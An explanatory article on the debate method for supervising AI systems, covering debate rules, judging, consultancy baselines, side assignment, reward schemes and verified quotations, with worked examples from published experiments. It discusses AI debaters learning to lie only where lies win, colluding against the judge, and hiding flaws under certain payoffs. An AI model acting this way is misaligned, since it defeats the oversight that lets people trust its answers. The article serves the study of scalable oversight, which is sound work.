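# Debates with one true side and one false side: how they are set up and how they are judged

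## The debate game and what its judge has to find out

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers the supervisor cannot check. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who decides which of them is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way of training. The systems earn a reward for winning, so over many debates they learn to argue in whatever way wins, and the hope is that this will be telling the truth.

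Developers already train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or rank a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. This works as long as the raters can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't, the same procedure trains models merely to sound truthful. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, gives the example of asking a model which molecules might be worth testing against a new disease. The model may be able to combine more information than any human chemist could, and for that reason no chemist can grade its answer by looking at it.

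A second system could help by pointing out flaws in the first one's answer. But the criticism may be wrong too, and the chemist may be no better at judging it. So the two systems should take turns replying until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to settle. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by a very strong program is good, but if two copies of the program play the game out from that move, the novice only has to count the score.

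### The rules

The game in its simplest form has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain equals the other's loss, and each debater tries only to make its own win more likely.

The judge needs an instruction for the fourth step, and Irving and colleagues offer this example: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The fifth step is meant to keep the debaters from going easy on each other, because a debater that spots a flaw and doesn't point it out gives up reward. After training, the system can stop after step two and simply answer.

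These rules let the debaters choose their answers, and even choose the same one. Most experimenters instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so they can count how often the judge gets it right. Papers often call the debaters "honest" and "dishonest". "True side" and "false side" are safer names, because they describe only which answer each debater has to defend, not how it argues.

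### Lying and refuting

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical matter, which could hold for some judges and questions and fail for others. The claim is plausible because a lie has to be consistent with everything else the debaters can see, and showing one inconsistency is enough to refute it.

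The claim could be false for several reasons. The judge may already believe the lie and refuse to change their mind. The refutation may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not, or it may be too long for the judge to follow. One debater may be so much stronger that the other fails to answer its lies. And sometimes there is no evidence to refute a lie with. If someone tosses a coin and never shows it, argument can't establish how it landed. Irving and colleagues also suggest a warning sign that people can check without knowing the right answer. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end of the debate, the debate isn't working.

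The evidence so far is mixed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that language models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, at least on questions about short stories. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the truth had an advantage only under some conditions, and the advantage was smaller when the persuader was an AI.

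The argument that winning debates would teach a system honesty if the claim is true relies on an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a toy debate, each debater chooses honesty or lying, and a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. Two debaters with the same strategy win equally often, so each averages zero. If an honest debater beats a liar with probability *p*, the honest debater averages *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and the liar averages 1 − 2*p*.

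If *p* is 0.7, a debater who lies while its opponent stays honest averages −0.4 instead of 0. Neither debater gains by switching, so mutual honesty is an equilibrium. If *p* is 0.4, a liar averages +0.2 against an honest opponent, and the only equilibrium is for both to lie. In this toy model, the central claim is that *p* is more than one half. The model also shows why an average over many questions can mislead. If *p* is high on most topics and low on a few, a debater who can recognise those few does best by lying only on them.

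Irving and colleagues also hope that in every equilibrium of the real game both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that training can get close to such an equilibrium. Neither follows from the central claim alone. Experiments with fixed sides bear on these hopes indirectly, because the false side can't switch to the correct answer. But if the true side beats every liar the experimenters can find, a debater free to choose its answer would do well to be honest.

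### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues describe a small version of the game for people to play. Two debaters see a photograph of either a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. They talk to the judge and can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater can also reveal one pixel of the photograph during the debate. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), explains that anything the debaters say could be a lie, but the pixel is guaranteed to be genuine.

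Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice says it is a cat, and Bob says it is a dog. So far the judge knows that one of them is wrong, but not which one.

Alice draws a small rectangle and says, "The center of this small rectangle is the cat's green eye." She is claiming both that the spot is green and that the green thing is an eye, and the judge has seen neither a green spot nor an eye. A single pixel could settle whether the spot is green, but not whether it is an eye.

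Bob can't admit to the eye, so he answers, "It's a dog playing in grass, and that's a blade of grass." He can still reveal one pixel, so if Alice had lied about the colour, he could have revealed the spot and won. Since he didn't, the judge can infer that he accepts the spot is green. This inference depends on Bob playing well. If he had already used his pixel, or hadn't noticed that the colour was wrong, his not revealing the spot would prove nothing. The judge still doesn't know whether the green is an eye or grass, since the colour fits both stories.

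Alice then draws a thin rectangle and replies that, if this were grass, there would be green at its top or bottom. The judge now has a test, but not yet its result. To use the test, the judge must already know that blades of grass are long, so a green patch belonging to one should continue up or down. Neither debater can show this by revealing a pixel, so a judge who had never seen grass could not assess Alice's reply.

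Now Bob needs another lie. If he says that there is green in the thin rectangle, Alice can reveal a pixel there. If he says that there isn't, he has to explain why the blade of grass stops. The debate goes on until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no plausible explanation left. Alice then reveals that pixel and wins.

At the end the judge has seen one pixel and knows that Bob, who could see the whole photograph, described that pixel wrongly. The judge still hasn't seen a cat, but infers "cat" because Bob's account of the green spot has failed, Alice's has held up, and the rules allow only two answers. OpenAI reported that the honest player tended to win when its staff played informally, even though they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fairer chance. Inventing a detailed lie under questioning is hard for a person, but we can't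 learn from informal games between people whether it is equally hard for a machine.

### Lying, misleading and being wrong

The judge in this game might be trying to find out whether a debater is lying, whether it presents its evidence fairly, or whether its answer is true. These questions are easy to confuse because in the cat game, answering one mostly answers the others. Bob has the false answer and lies to defend it, so a judge who catches the lie can tell which answer is true.

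Whether a debater is lying, whether it presents the evidence fairly and whether its answer is true are separate questions. A debater lies when it asserts something it believes is false, so one that misreads a document and repeats the mistake is wrong but isn't lying. Fair presentation depends on what the debater chose to show and what it left out. Whether the answer is true depends only on the photograph. Bob could have revealed a brown pixel from a sofa and truthfully said it was brown, leaving the judge to think of a dog's coat. He would have said nothing false, but the judge would have been further from the answer than before.

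These can differ widely, as in an invented dispute over whether the water from a town's well is safe to drink. The town tested the water four times this year. In January, February and March, the lead was below the legal limit. In April, after a contractor replaced a pipe, it was far above the limit and has stayed there. The correct answer is that the water is unsafe.

The true side has the correct answer, but to strengthen its case it claims that all four tests found too much lead, which it knows is false. The false side wrongly argues that the water is safe, and supports this with the true statement that the January, February and March tests all found lead below the limit.

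The judge needs the April test result to decide whether the water is safe, and has to keep asking for it even after catching a debater in a lie. If the judge asks only which debater lied, they will catch the true side and wrongly declare the water safe. Asking only whether the evidence is fair will lead them to notice that the false side skipped April, which is a good reason to distrust its case but does not show what the test found.

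Whoever writes the judge's instructions may have to choose between encouraging honesty and answering the original question. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater has exposed it, even if the outcome no longer answers that question. That makes sense for training honest debaters, but much less for someone who needs to know whether the water is safe to drink.

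### What a debate has to beat

A judge who picks the right answer after a debate might have picked it without the debate, so experimenters compare debate with two simpler conditions.

In the first, the judge answers the question without hearing any argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call this direct question-answering in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and Khan and colleagues call it the naive judge. It measures what the judge already knew or could guess. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) got similar information in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by asking the same judge before and after the debate.

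The other condition is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single consultant argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the consultant. They gave the consultant twice the space that each debater had, so that the judge saw the same amount of argument per round in both conditions and the main difference was the missing opponent. They meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the consultant defends wrong answers deliberately. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also compares consultancy to ordinary chatbot use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. When human consultants misled the judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, about half of the errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, which is the same problem as the missing April test.

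Forcing the adviser to be wrong half the time may make consultancy too easy for debate to beat, as Kenton and colleagues note about their own comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by having the judge assess an answer that a stronger model gave, so nobody has to defend a falsehood on purpose. Comparing debate with the judge alone is also useful, because debate can beat a bad adviser and still leave the judge no better off than with no advice.

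The debaters also need some advantage over the judge, or the experiment does not test supervision. The experimenter can create an information gap by showing the debaters material that the judge cannot see. Irving and colleagues did this with the photograph because the AI systems of 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks, so they gave the debaters more knowledge as a substitute for better reasoning. Michael and colleagues did the same with science-fiction stories, and it worked well as a control, since in 91% of their debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer. However, the gap shrinks as the debaters quote from the hidden material. Bowman notes that a long enough debate would show the judge the entire story, so such experiments need tight limits on length.

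The alternative is to use debaters more capable than the judge and hide nothing. Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming and logic. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments, with human non-experts and a range of other models as judges. This setup is closer to the situation people worry about but harder to control, because experimenters can't withhold what a judge already knows. One of Carro and colleagues' judges, GPT-5.2, picked the correct statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate, in the runs where the experimenters had not primed it with a belief. The size of the ability gap between debater and judge is also uncertain, because they inferred it from the models' standing on general benchmarks, which they acknowledge is a limited measure.

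The two kinds of gap call for different help from the debaters. When the story is hidden, the judge mainly needs them to find and quote the right passage. When the judge can already see the whole of a mathematical proof, they need to explain a difficult step so that the judge can check it, and a debater who is good at finding quotations may be bad at explaining. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than alone when a text was hidden from them, and that the results were mixed when there was no hidden text.

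## Who defends which answer, and what each is paid

Before the arguing starts, someone has to settle which answer each debater will defend. The main options are:

- Both debaters choose freely, and may choose the same answer.
- Alice answers first, and Bob must then give a different answer.
- Alice and Bob answer at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice.
- The experimenter takes a question with two possible answers and gives one to each debater at random. This is an assigned debate.
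- Alice picks one of two answers and Bob has to defend the other. Kenton and colleagues call this an open debate.

This looks like housekeeping, but it affects what the judge can guess before reading a word, and what a debater learns from winning.

### Choosing an answer or receiving one

Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to choose their own answers. In one of their examples, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob, after hearing her answer, says Bali. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Bob wins whenever a better place than Alice's exists, so Alice is safe only if she names the best place. If an experimenter assigns them Alaska and Bali instead, neither has a reason to suggest a third place, even if it is better.

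They also thought free choice was safer because "no one is forced to lie". A debater may still end up lying, but only if lying wins, and the developers don't deliberately train any debater to deceive.

Their experiments instead assign one player to be honest and the other to lie, partly because two people who were free to choose might both tell the truth out of habit, which would leave the judge untested. To connect the experiments to the proposal, they argue that honesty must be the optimal strategy if it beats any liar.

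The game theory here is correct, much as in the toy debate earlier. A strategy that lies even some of the time would have an average payoff below zero against an honest one, and no equilibrium strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game can do that.

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate with images of handwritten digits. Both players saw the digit, claimed a label for it, and took turns revealing six pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. They couldn't fake a pixel, so the liar could lie only by claiming the wrong digit. A search algorithm tried all nine wrong digits for each image, and the liar won if the judge chose any of them over the correct one. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images.

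On the other 11.1%, then, some lie beat the truth, and a debater free to choose its answer would do best to lie on exactly those images. It might well learn which ones they are, because the successful lies weren't scattered evenly. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. (This is probably in part an artefact of the rules. Players could only reveal pixels with ink in them, so the honest player couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.)

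A second gap is that in ordinary language, the true side can exaggerate or invent evidence, as it did in the dispute about the well. This can't happen in the digit game, where the label is the only false thing a player can say. An experiment in which the true answer always wins shows that debaters who can choose their answer should choose the true one. It doesn't show that they should argue for it honestly, unless someone also compares honest defenders of the true answer with dishonest ones.

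For measuring how well judges do, it is still better to assign sides, and it also helps to record both answers before the debate starts. When the liar in the digit game didn't have to name a digit in advance, and won if the judge settled on any wrong one, the honest player's share of wins fell from 88.9% to 74.4%.

In open debate, the experimenter still knows that one debater is right, but also sees which answer the choosing debater prefers when nobody has told it which to defend. Evidence below suggests it would be a mistake to treat that preference as the debater's belief.

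### The debater who answers second

In 2020 Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of AI agents, started an online discussion of how a human should judge debates. One problem it covered gets worse as the debaters improve. If Bob must disagree with whatever Alice says, and Alice is trained well enough to give the best available answer, Bob has to defend a worse one. The judge therefore knows that Bob is probably lying.

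Suppose Alice's answers have been right 95% of the time, and Bob raises an objection that is four times as likely to come up when she is wrong as when she is right. The objection is decent evidence against her, but it only lowers the odds that she is right from 19:1 to 19:4, so the judge still gives her answer about an 83% chance of being right. Alice wins, even when Bob's objection is sound. The training that made her honest then stops keeping her honest, because she can get away with some carelessness or dishonesty.

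If both debaters answer at once, the judge loses this clue. But the debaters are usually copies of the same network, so they will often give the same answer, good or bad, and have nothing to argue about. Requiring different answers doesn't solve this either, because a procedure that pushes both debaters away from the best answer leaves both defending something false.

The participants proposed several repairs, and each has a cost.

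The simplest way to get two different answers is to draw again whenever they match. If that means moving on to a new question, the debaters never train on the questions where they agree, and early in training they may agree only because they are copies. If it means drawing new answers to the same question, it could take many draws. Demski worried that training would also remove the randomness that produces different answers, since most random departures from a network's usual answer make it worse. One reply was that standard techniques can handle this. Developers could deliberately pick differing answers and correct for how unlikely they were, or give the debaters a small bonus for variety and phase it out later. Demski agreed that some version of this would probably work. A person or a model still has to decide when two answers count as the same.

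Another fix is to have Alice still answer first but hide the order from the judge. The debaters then have a reason to reveal it. Alice can argue that Bob's answer looks like one a person would pick after seeing hers, and if that's convincing, the judge should take it seriously. The order is even harder to hide if the debaters can inspect each other's internal computations, because Alice could then show that Bob's network had her answer as an input. Developers might want such inspection for other reasons, and would then have to choose between allowing it and keeping the order secret.

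A more elaborate version uses four AI systems to keep the secret. Two only write answers. A coin toss, which the judge doesn't see, makes one the proponent and the other the opponent. The proponent earns the probability that the judge finally gives its answer, and the opponent loses the same amount. A separate pair then argues over the two answers. These arguers don't know the result of the toss and can't see the internals of the systems that wrote the answers, so neither can prove which answer came from the proponent. This may work, but it doubles the number of systems to train. A judge who has seen hundreds of good answers may also get used to giving high scores and stop reading closely, whatever the order.

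Vanessa Kosoy suggested using multiple-choice questions and assigning the positions in advance. If a coin toss decides who defends which of two answers, the judge starts with no reason to suspect either debater, so the ordering problem mostly disappears. Demski accepted this, but noted that when debaters don't choose their answers, the experimenter can no longer ask whether they would choose the true one, only whether false answers usually lose given enough time.

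Scott Garrabrant made the most radical proposal, which was to let the two teams defend unrelated claims. One team defends claim A and criticises the case for claim B, while the other defends B and criticises the case for A. The judge decides which team did better. This avoids the problem of both sides giving the same answer, and nobody has to work out whether two answers exclude each other, which can be hard. For example, if the question is how to irrigate a region, one debater might talk about fluid mechanics and the other about who should pay, and it isn't obvious that they disagree.

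The drawback is that the systems learn to defend claims without directly learning to answer questions. To get an answer, a user has to ask a system to defend a sentence such as "You will convince me that the best forecast for tomorrow is the first one you mention." The judge also has to compare good arguments for two unrelated claims, which is probably harder than comparing two answers to the same question.

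### Questions without two clean answers

Assigning positions works best of these remedies, but it requires questions with two clear answers. Demski relayed Misha Yagudin's objection that questions which look binary rarely are. The best answer is often "it depends" or "both are wrong", and sometimes an expert helps most by pointing out a false assumption in the question. If the rules allow only "yes" and "no", the debaters will spend their time arguing about what the question means.

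Suppose a well's water is fine for washing but dangerous to drink, and someone asks whether it's safe to use. Neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is right without qualification. A debater that can choose its answer can say that it depends on the use. Irving and colleagues would even let a debater answer that the question can't be settled, provided it can defend that answer against an opponent who disagrees. In an assigned debate, one debater has to defend "safe" and the other "unsafe", so neither can argue for a different answer.

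Michael and colleagues avoided most of this by taking both sides' answers from multiple-choice reading questions. Each question had four answers, one of them correct. They kept the correct one and the wrong one that careful readers had most often picked as the best distractor. They also told the judges how the questions came about and rewarded them for finding the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. The judge could then settle an ambiguity by considering what the writer probably had in mind.

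A user with a real question has no answer key. The meaning of "safe to use" depends on what the user wants the water for, so the debaters may need to ask before they commit to an answer. Fixing the sides too early can exclude the right answer. Michael and colleagues suggest letting the debaters ask first, but warn that a debater could use this negotiation to talk the judge into a reading of the question that suits its answer and harms the judge.

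### Is the false side lying?

We can't tell whether a debater is lying from the assignment alone, because lying depends on what the debater believes. A debater who is assigned the true answer but thinks it's false may be lying even while leading the judge to the correct verdict. When everyone knows that a coin flip decided who defends which answer, "the water is safe" is closer to a lawyer's plea than to a statement of belief. That may excuse the claim about the answer, but it doesn't excuse inventing a test result.

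The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie may not apply to a debater that sincerely believes its wrong answer, since it might argue just as well as its opponent. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what the models believed before making them debate.

They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and threw out every one on which any model did not keep its position, which left 145.

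Next they asked the models which side they would like to defend, and described a judge whose character clashed with the model's belief. If the model put duty above revenge, for example, the judge might be a vindictive person who approves of vigilantes. The models frequently switched to the side this judge would like. With no description of the judge they rarely switched. So a debater that picks its own side, as in open debate, may be telling us what it thinks will win. (Kenton and colleagues gave their debaters only the question at this point, without saying what the choice was for, which may make the problem smaller in their case.)

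The models then debated each other in every pairing, on both sides of each question, with three turns of about 200 words each. The real judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and was given no invented character. Carro and colleagues rated the debaters with Elo, the system used in chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. When both sides wrote at the same time, o3 scored +110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored +12.9, so o3 should win about 64% of their debates. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below zero.

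All four models received higher ratings when they argued for what they believed than when they argued against it. The same was roughly true in consultancy, where there is no opponent. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

But Carro and colleagues also found that another model, GPT-5-chat, tended to prefer arguments against the debater's belief. It compared pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against, without being told which was which. It judged the arguments against the belief clearer and more relevant for all four debaters, and these arguments tended to contain more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so lead to more elaborate arguments, as it seems to in people, though they doubt how far this applies to AI systems.

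Both results could also be explained by the judge agreeing with the debaters' beliefs. Across simultaneous debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior opinions probably mattered a lot, but they didn't measure them. Some of the questions are also lopsided, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. All the models, including the one judging the debate, presumably oppose it. A debater who has to defend the bribe may need more evidence and more attacks, and may lose even after writing the better argument.

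The experiment shows that these models did better when defending their stated beliefs, but not that sincerity was the reason. To separate the effect of sincerity from that of the judge's leaning, someone would have to test questions on which the judge leans against the debater's belief. The questions in the experiment also have no correct answers, so we can't learn from the results whether sincere debaters lead judges to the truth. Carro and colleagues admit that consistent answers are weak evidence of belief.

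Speaking order, as distinct from the order in which debaters chose their answers, also had a large effect in the same experiments. Carro and colleagues ran debates in which the second speaker saw the first speaker's latest argument before replying. In five of the six pairings of models, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance. This may be because the second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and the last word. In the digit game, the honest player also did better when it moved second, winning 90.4% of the time compared with 87.4% when it moved first.

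Irving and colleagues list some ways to deal with this. The debaters can write at the same time. They can hold two debates with the order reversed, though the judge then has twice as much to read. Or, if the judge gives scores rather than just naming a winner, the first speaker can get a few points' head start, as the second player does in Go.

Michael and colleagues had their debaters write opening statements at the same time and then take turns. Writing the openings at the same time was partly meant to make the false side invent its story without seeing the true side's case. Taking turns afterward made the argument easier to follow. The judge saw neither speech in a round until both were ready, because the false side often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed which side was false.

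### Paying the debaters

The simplest reward scheme gives a debater +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Irving and colleagues point out that it encourages a debater who is behind to be reckless. Suppose the judge gives Alice's answer a 40% probability and will pick whichever answer is more probable at the end. Alice has one more argument, which has a 20% chance of raising her to 60% but will otherwise annoy the judge and drop her to 5%. If she keeps quiet, she is certain to lose and get −1. If she makes the argument, her average reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so she makes it. The argument may be a subtle point that the judge ought to hear, but it may equally be a lie.

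Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge award Alice any score from −1 to +1 and giving Bob the negative of it. If the judge reports a probability *p* for Alice's answer, and the only alternative is Bob's, the natural version is

Alice's reward = 2*p* − 1, Bob's reward = 1 − 2*p*.

If the judge gives Alice 75%, she gets +0.5 and Bob gets −0.5. The rewards are zero-sum whatever the judge thinks. This scheme also makes the long shot unattractive, since Alice gets −0.2 if she keeps quiet and averages 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.9), or −0.68, if she tries it. However, the judge has to come up with a sensible probability, which is more work than naming a winner.

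Michael and colleagues used a logarithm instead. In their formula debater *i* scores

*S*ᵢ = log₂(*p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the judge gives to that debater's answer at the end. The score is zero if the judge is certain that the debater is right, and negative otherwise. The two payments compare like this:

| Judge's probability for Alice | Linear reward: Alice, Bob | Logarithmic reward: Alice, Bob | Logarithmic total |
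|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −2 |
| 75% | +0.5, −0.5 | −0.42, −2 | −2.42 |
| 90% | +0.8, −0.8 | −0.15, −3.32 | −3.47 |

Any change in the judge's probability that helps Alice still hurts Bob, but the game isn't zero-sum because their payoffs don't add up to a constant. The total is log₂(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is highest when the judge is undecided and falls as the judge becomes surer of either answer.

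The choice of reward can change what the debaters do. Suppose the judge gives Alice's answer a 50% chance of being right, and Alice has spotted a serious flaw in Bob's case that is hard to explain. If she raises it, there is a 60% chance that the judge understands and moves to 90%, and a 40% chance that the judge misunderstands and moves to 10%. With the linear reward, she averages +0.16 by raising it and 0 by keeping quiet, so she raises it. With the logarithmic reward, she averages about −1.42 by raising it and −1 by keeping quiet. Bob also does worse if she raises it, averaging about −2.05, so both debaters prefer that the judge not hear about the flaw.

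It's hard to say how much this affected Michael and colleagues' debaters, who were people competing for places on leaderboards. A system trained on the score might well learn it. An easy fix that keeps the logarithms is to reward each debater with its own score minus the opponent's. The two rewards then sum to zero, so Alice raises the flaw.

Logarithms make much more sense for the judge, whom Michael and colleagues scored by

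*S*ⱼ = log₂(*p*\*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p*\* is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. A judge who is 75% sure gets the best average score by reporting exactly 75%. If the score were just *p*\* itself, the same judge would do best to claim 100%. A debater doesn't report a probability, so there's no need to choose a reward for it that has this property.

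The 0.05*t* is a deduction for the judge's time. A judge who is 90% sure gains points overall from another round if it will raise that to 92%. The deduction doesn't apply to the debaters, because if it did, a debater who expected to lose could save points by losing faster, for instance by making a worse argument.

### Whether one debater's gain must be the other's loss

In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Vojtěch Kovařík argues that rewarding AI debaters for reaching a good answer together would probably break the method, though it seems sensible in ordinary discussions. The judge relies on each debater to expose flaws in the other's case. If the debaters share some of the reward, each has to weigh the benefit of exposing a flaw against the loss to their combined reward.

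His example is a rule that penalises both debaters if the debate ends inconclusively. Suppose Alice notices a fatal flaw in Bob's proposal, and pointing it out would raise her chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. Kovařík doesn't give the other odds, but the example works if she starts at 50% and the 5 points apply only when the judge isn't confused. She then wins with probability 0.9 × 0.55, or 49.5%, and loses with probability 40.5%. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, staying silent averages 0. Pointing out the flaw averages +0.09 if confusion counts as a draw, so she should do it, but −0.01 if confusion counts as a loss for both, so she does better by staying silent.

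Irving and colleagues had a similar worry about giving both debaters a bonus when both are honest. Nobody can define honesty well enough to check for it, so the debaters could earn the bonus by telling consistent lies.

Some commenters replying to Kovařík argued that zero-sum rewards don't guarantee that debaters will oppose each other. Training may give the two debaters different proxies for winning. In one commenter's example, one system's goal is to have a human finger near the button that awards it the win, and the other's is to keep current from flowing through the wire behind that button. These goals were perfectly opposed during training, because a finger on the button always meant a current. But the systems could satisfy both goals by agreeing to unplug the button and then press it against the human. Systems with different beliefs can also find bargains. If Alice thinks a sweet is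 chocolate and Bob, who hates her, thinks it's poison, both will be happy for her to eat it.

Kovařík answered that copies of one model should mostly share their beliefs, and that making a system care only about winning by argument is a problem for any advanced AI, with or without debate. This seems fair, but it means his case for zero-sum rewards applies only once someone has solved that problem.

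Demski came to the opposite conclusion in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. (Factored cognition means answering a hard question by breaking it into easier ones.) He wanted debaters to concede honestly when beaten. A debater who only cares about the final verdict has no reason to do that, because one more dishonest argument might be the last one in the debate.

So he proposed that the judge score each argument as it is made. A debater who seems to decisively refute the previous argument gets +1, and the debater who made that argument gets −2. Conceding carries no further penalty. In his example, someone asks how to spend $100. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the user may have to move to a flat that bans pets, and proposes donuts for the office instead. The judge is convinced, so the first AI gets −2 and the second gets +1. The first replies that a friend would take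 the kitten, and that people at the office hardly eat donuts. The judge is convinced again, so the first AI gets +1 and the second gets −2. The second AI then concedes, and both finish with −1.

The penalty is −2 because the debate may stop at any moment. Suppose a losing debater can produce a fake refutation that will fool the judge until the opponent exposes it. The debater gains 1 point immediately. With probability *e* the debate ends there, and otherwise the debater loses points to the penalty. If the penalty is 1 point, the fake is worth 1 − (1 − *e*) = *e* on average, so lying is always better than conceding. If the penalty is 2 points, the fake is worth 2*e* − 1, so the debater should concede as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to stop.

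Demski saw another advantage. If researchers ever learn to detect lying inside a neural network, they could penalise it in both debaters, which would be hard to do in a debate where one side has to defend a falsehood. But this only works if the second debater may concede without giving an answer of its own, since otherwise a very good first answer would force it to lie.

He also accepted that Kovařík's worry applies to his scheme. If convincing fakes are always available, each debater can gain one point by making the other lose two, so conceding as early as possible is safest. Honest debaters would also concede early, because they'd have nothing to object to. A developer who saw many short debates couldn't tell whether the debaters were being honest or protecting themselves from fakes, and the systems would get little practice at refuting lies.

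Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pressed him on why the payoff couldn't be zero-sum. Shah argued that honesty already wins under an ordinary zero-sum reward if an honest argument can ever leave the opponent without a convincing reply and the debate is long enough to get there. If no honest argument can do this, he reasoned, then every argument has a convincing reply and nothing in the game separates honest arguments from dishonest ones, so no scoring rule could make honesty the only equilibrium.

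Shah thought Demski's rule might make this second situation worse. Suppose Alice opens with a lie. Bob can expose it and get +1, but if Alice is more likely than not to respond with a convincing but false reply, he expects to lose more than he gains. So he concedes, and the lie stands. Under a zero-sum rule, conceding would mean losing, so he would at least challenge the lie.

Demski later added a note to his essay conceding that he had given little argument for preferring his payoff. He still thought that honest refutations might be easier to find than fake ones, so training could settle on honesty even if a clever enough debater could always find a fake one. He may be right, but easier honest refutations would also help debaters under a zero-sum reward.

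## Evidence the judge can rely on

Two debaters can't settle how a hidden coin landed, because the result is the only relevant fact and the judge can't see it. Irving and colleagues use this example to explain why debaters must be unable to fake anything they reveal from a hidden source. In the cat game, one genuine pixel was enough to settle the debate because the debaters had already committed to conflicting claims about it.

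Khan and colleagues tested how much genuine evidence helps a judge. They had copies of GPT-4-Turbo argue about short stories in front of a judge, also GPT-4-Turbo, that couldn't read the stories. In one version the debaters could both argue and quote from the story, and a program checked the quotations. In another they could only argue, and in a third they could only quote. The judge did worst with arguments alone, as one would expect, since a debater with the wrong answer can invent a different story in which that answer is right.

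More surprisingly, the judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments helped the false side more than the true side. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway because people find them more natural to read. The result may hold only for questions about stories, since quoting a proof doesn't explain a hard step in it.

### Checking quotations and sources

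Khan and colleagues check a quotation like this:

1. The debater puts markers around the words it claims to be quoting.
2. A program strips the punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and from the story, and looks for an exact match.
3. The program labels the quotation verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. It skips quotations without markers.
4. The judge reads the labelled argument, with instructions to trust only the verified quotations.

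Kenton and colleagues adapted these instructions and told their judges that words in ordinary quotation marks also count as unverified.

This is a narrow check. Because the program ignores punctuation, a debater could turn a character's question into a statement by dropping the question mark, and the quotation would still pass. But a quotation fails if the debater accidentally gets one word wrong, even if the meaning is the same. The labels also help only if the judge uses them, and Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations anyway.

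The limits on quoting can be tight. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations. Their stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of a typical story in each round. By the end of a debate between people, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story on average.

A limit also means that a debater who repeats a quotation has less room for new evidence. When GPT-4 debated, 35% of the quoted material had already been quoted in the debate, compared with 3% when people debated. Human consultants, who had no opponent, quoted more per round than two human debaters combined. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant's unsupported claim has little credibility, while a debater's claim gains some if the opponent can't refute it.

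Evidence is harder to check outside fiction. A question about a story is a question about its text, so a genuine quotation comes directly from what is in dispute. The instructions to debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) include a model piece of evidence, that dolphins sleep with half of their brain at a time, marked as verified and followed by a link to a source. They also include a warning about deductions for unverified evidence and for citing the same evidence in every round. But even if the link is real and the source makes the claim, the claim may still be false.

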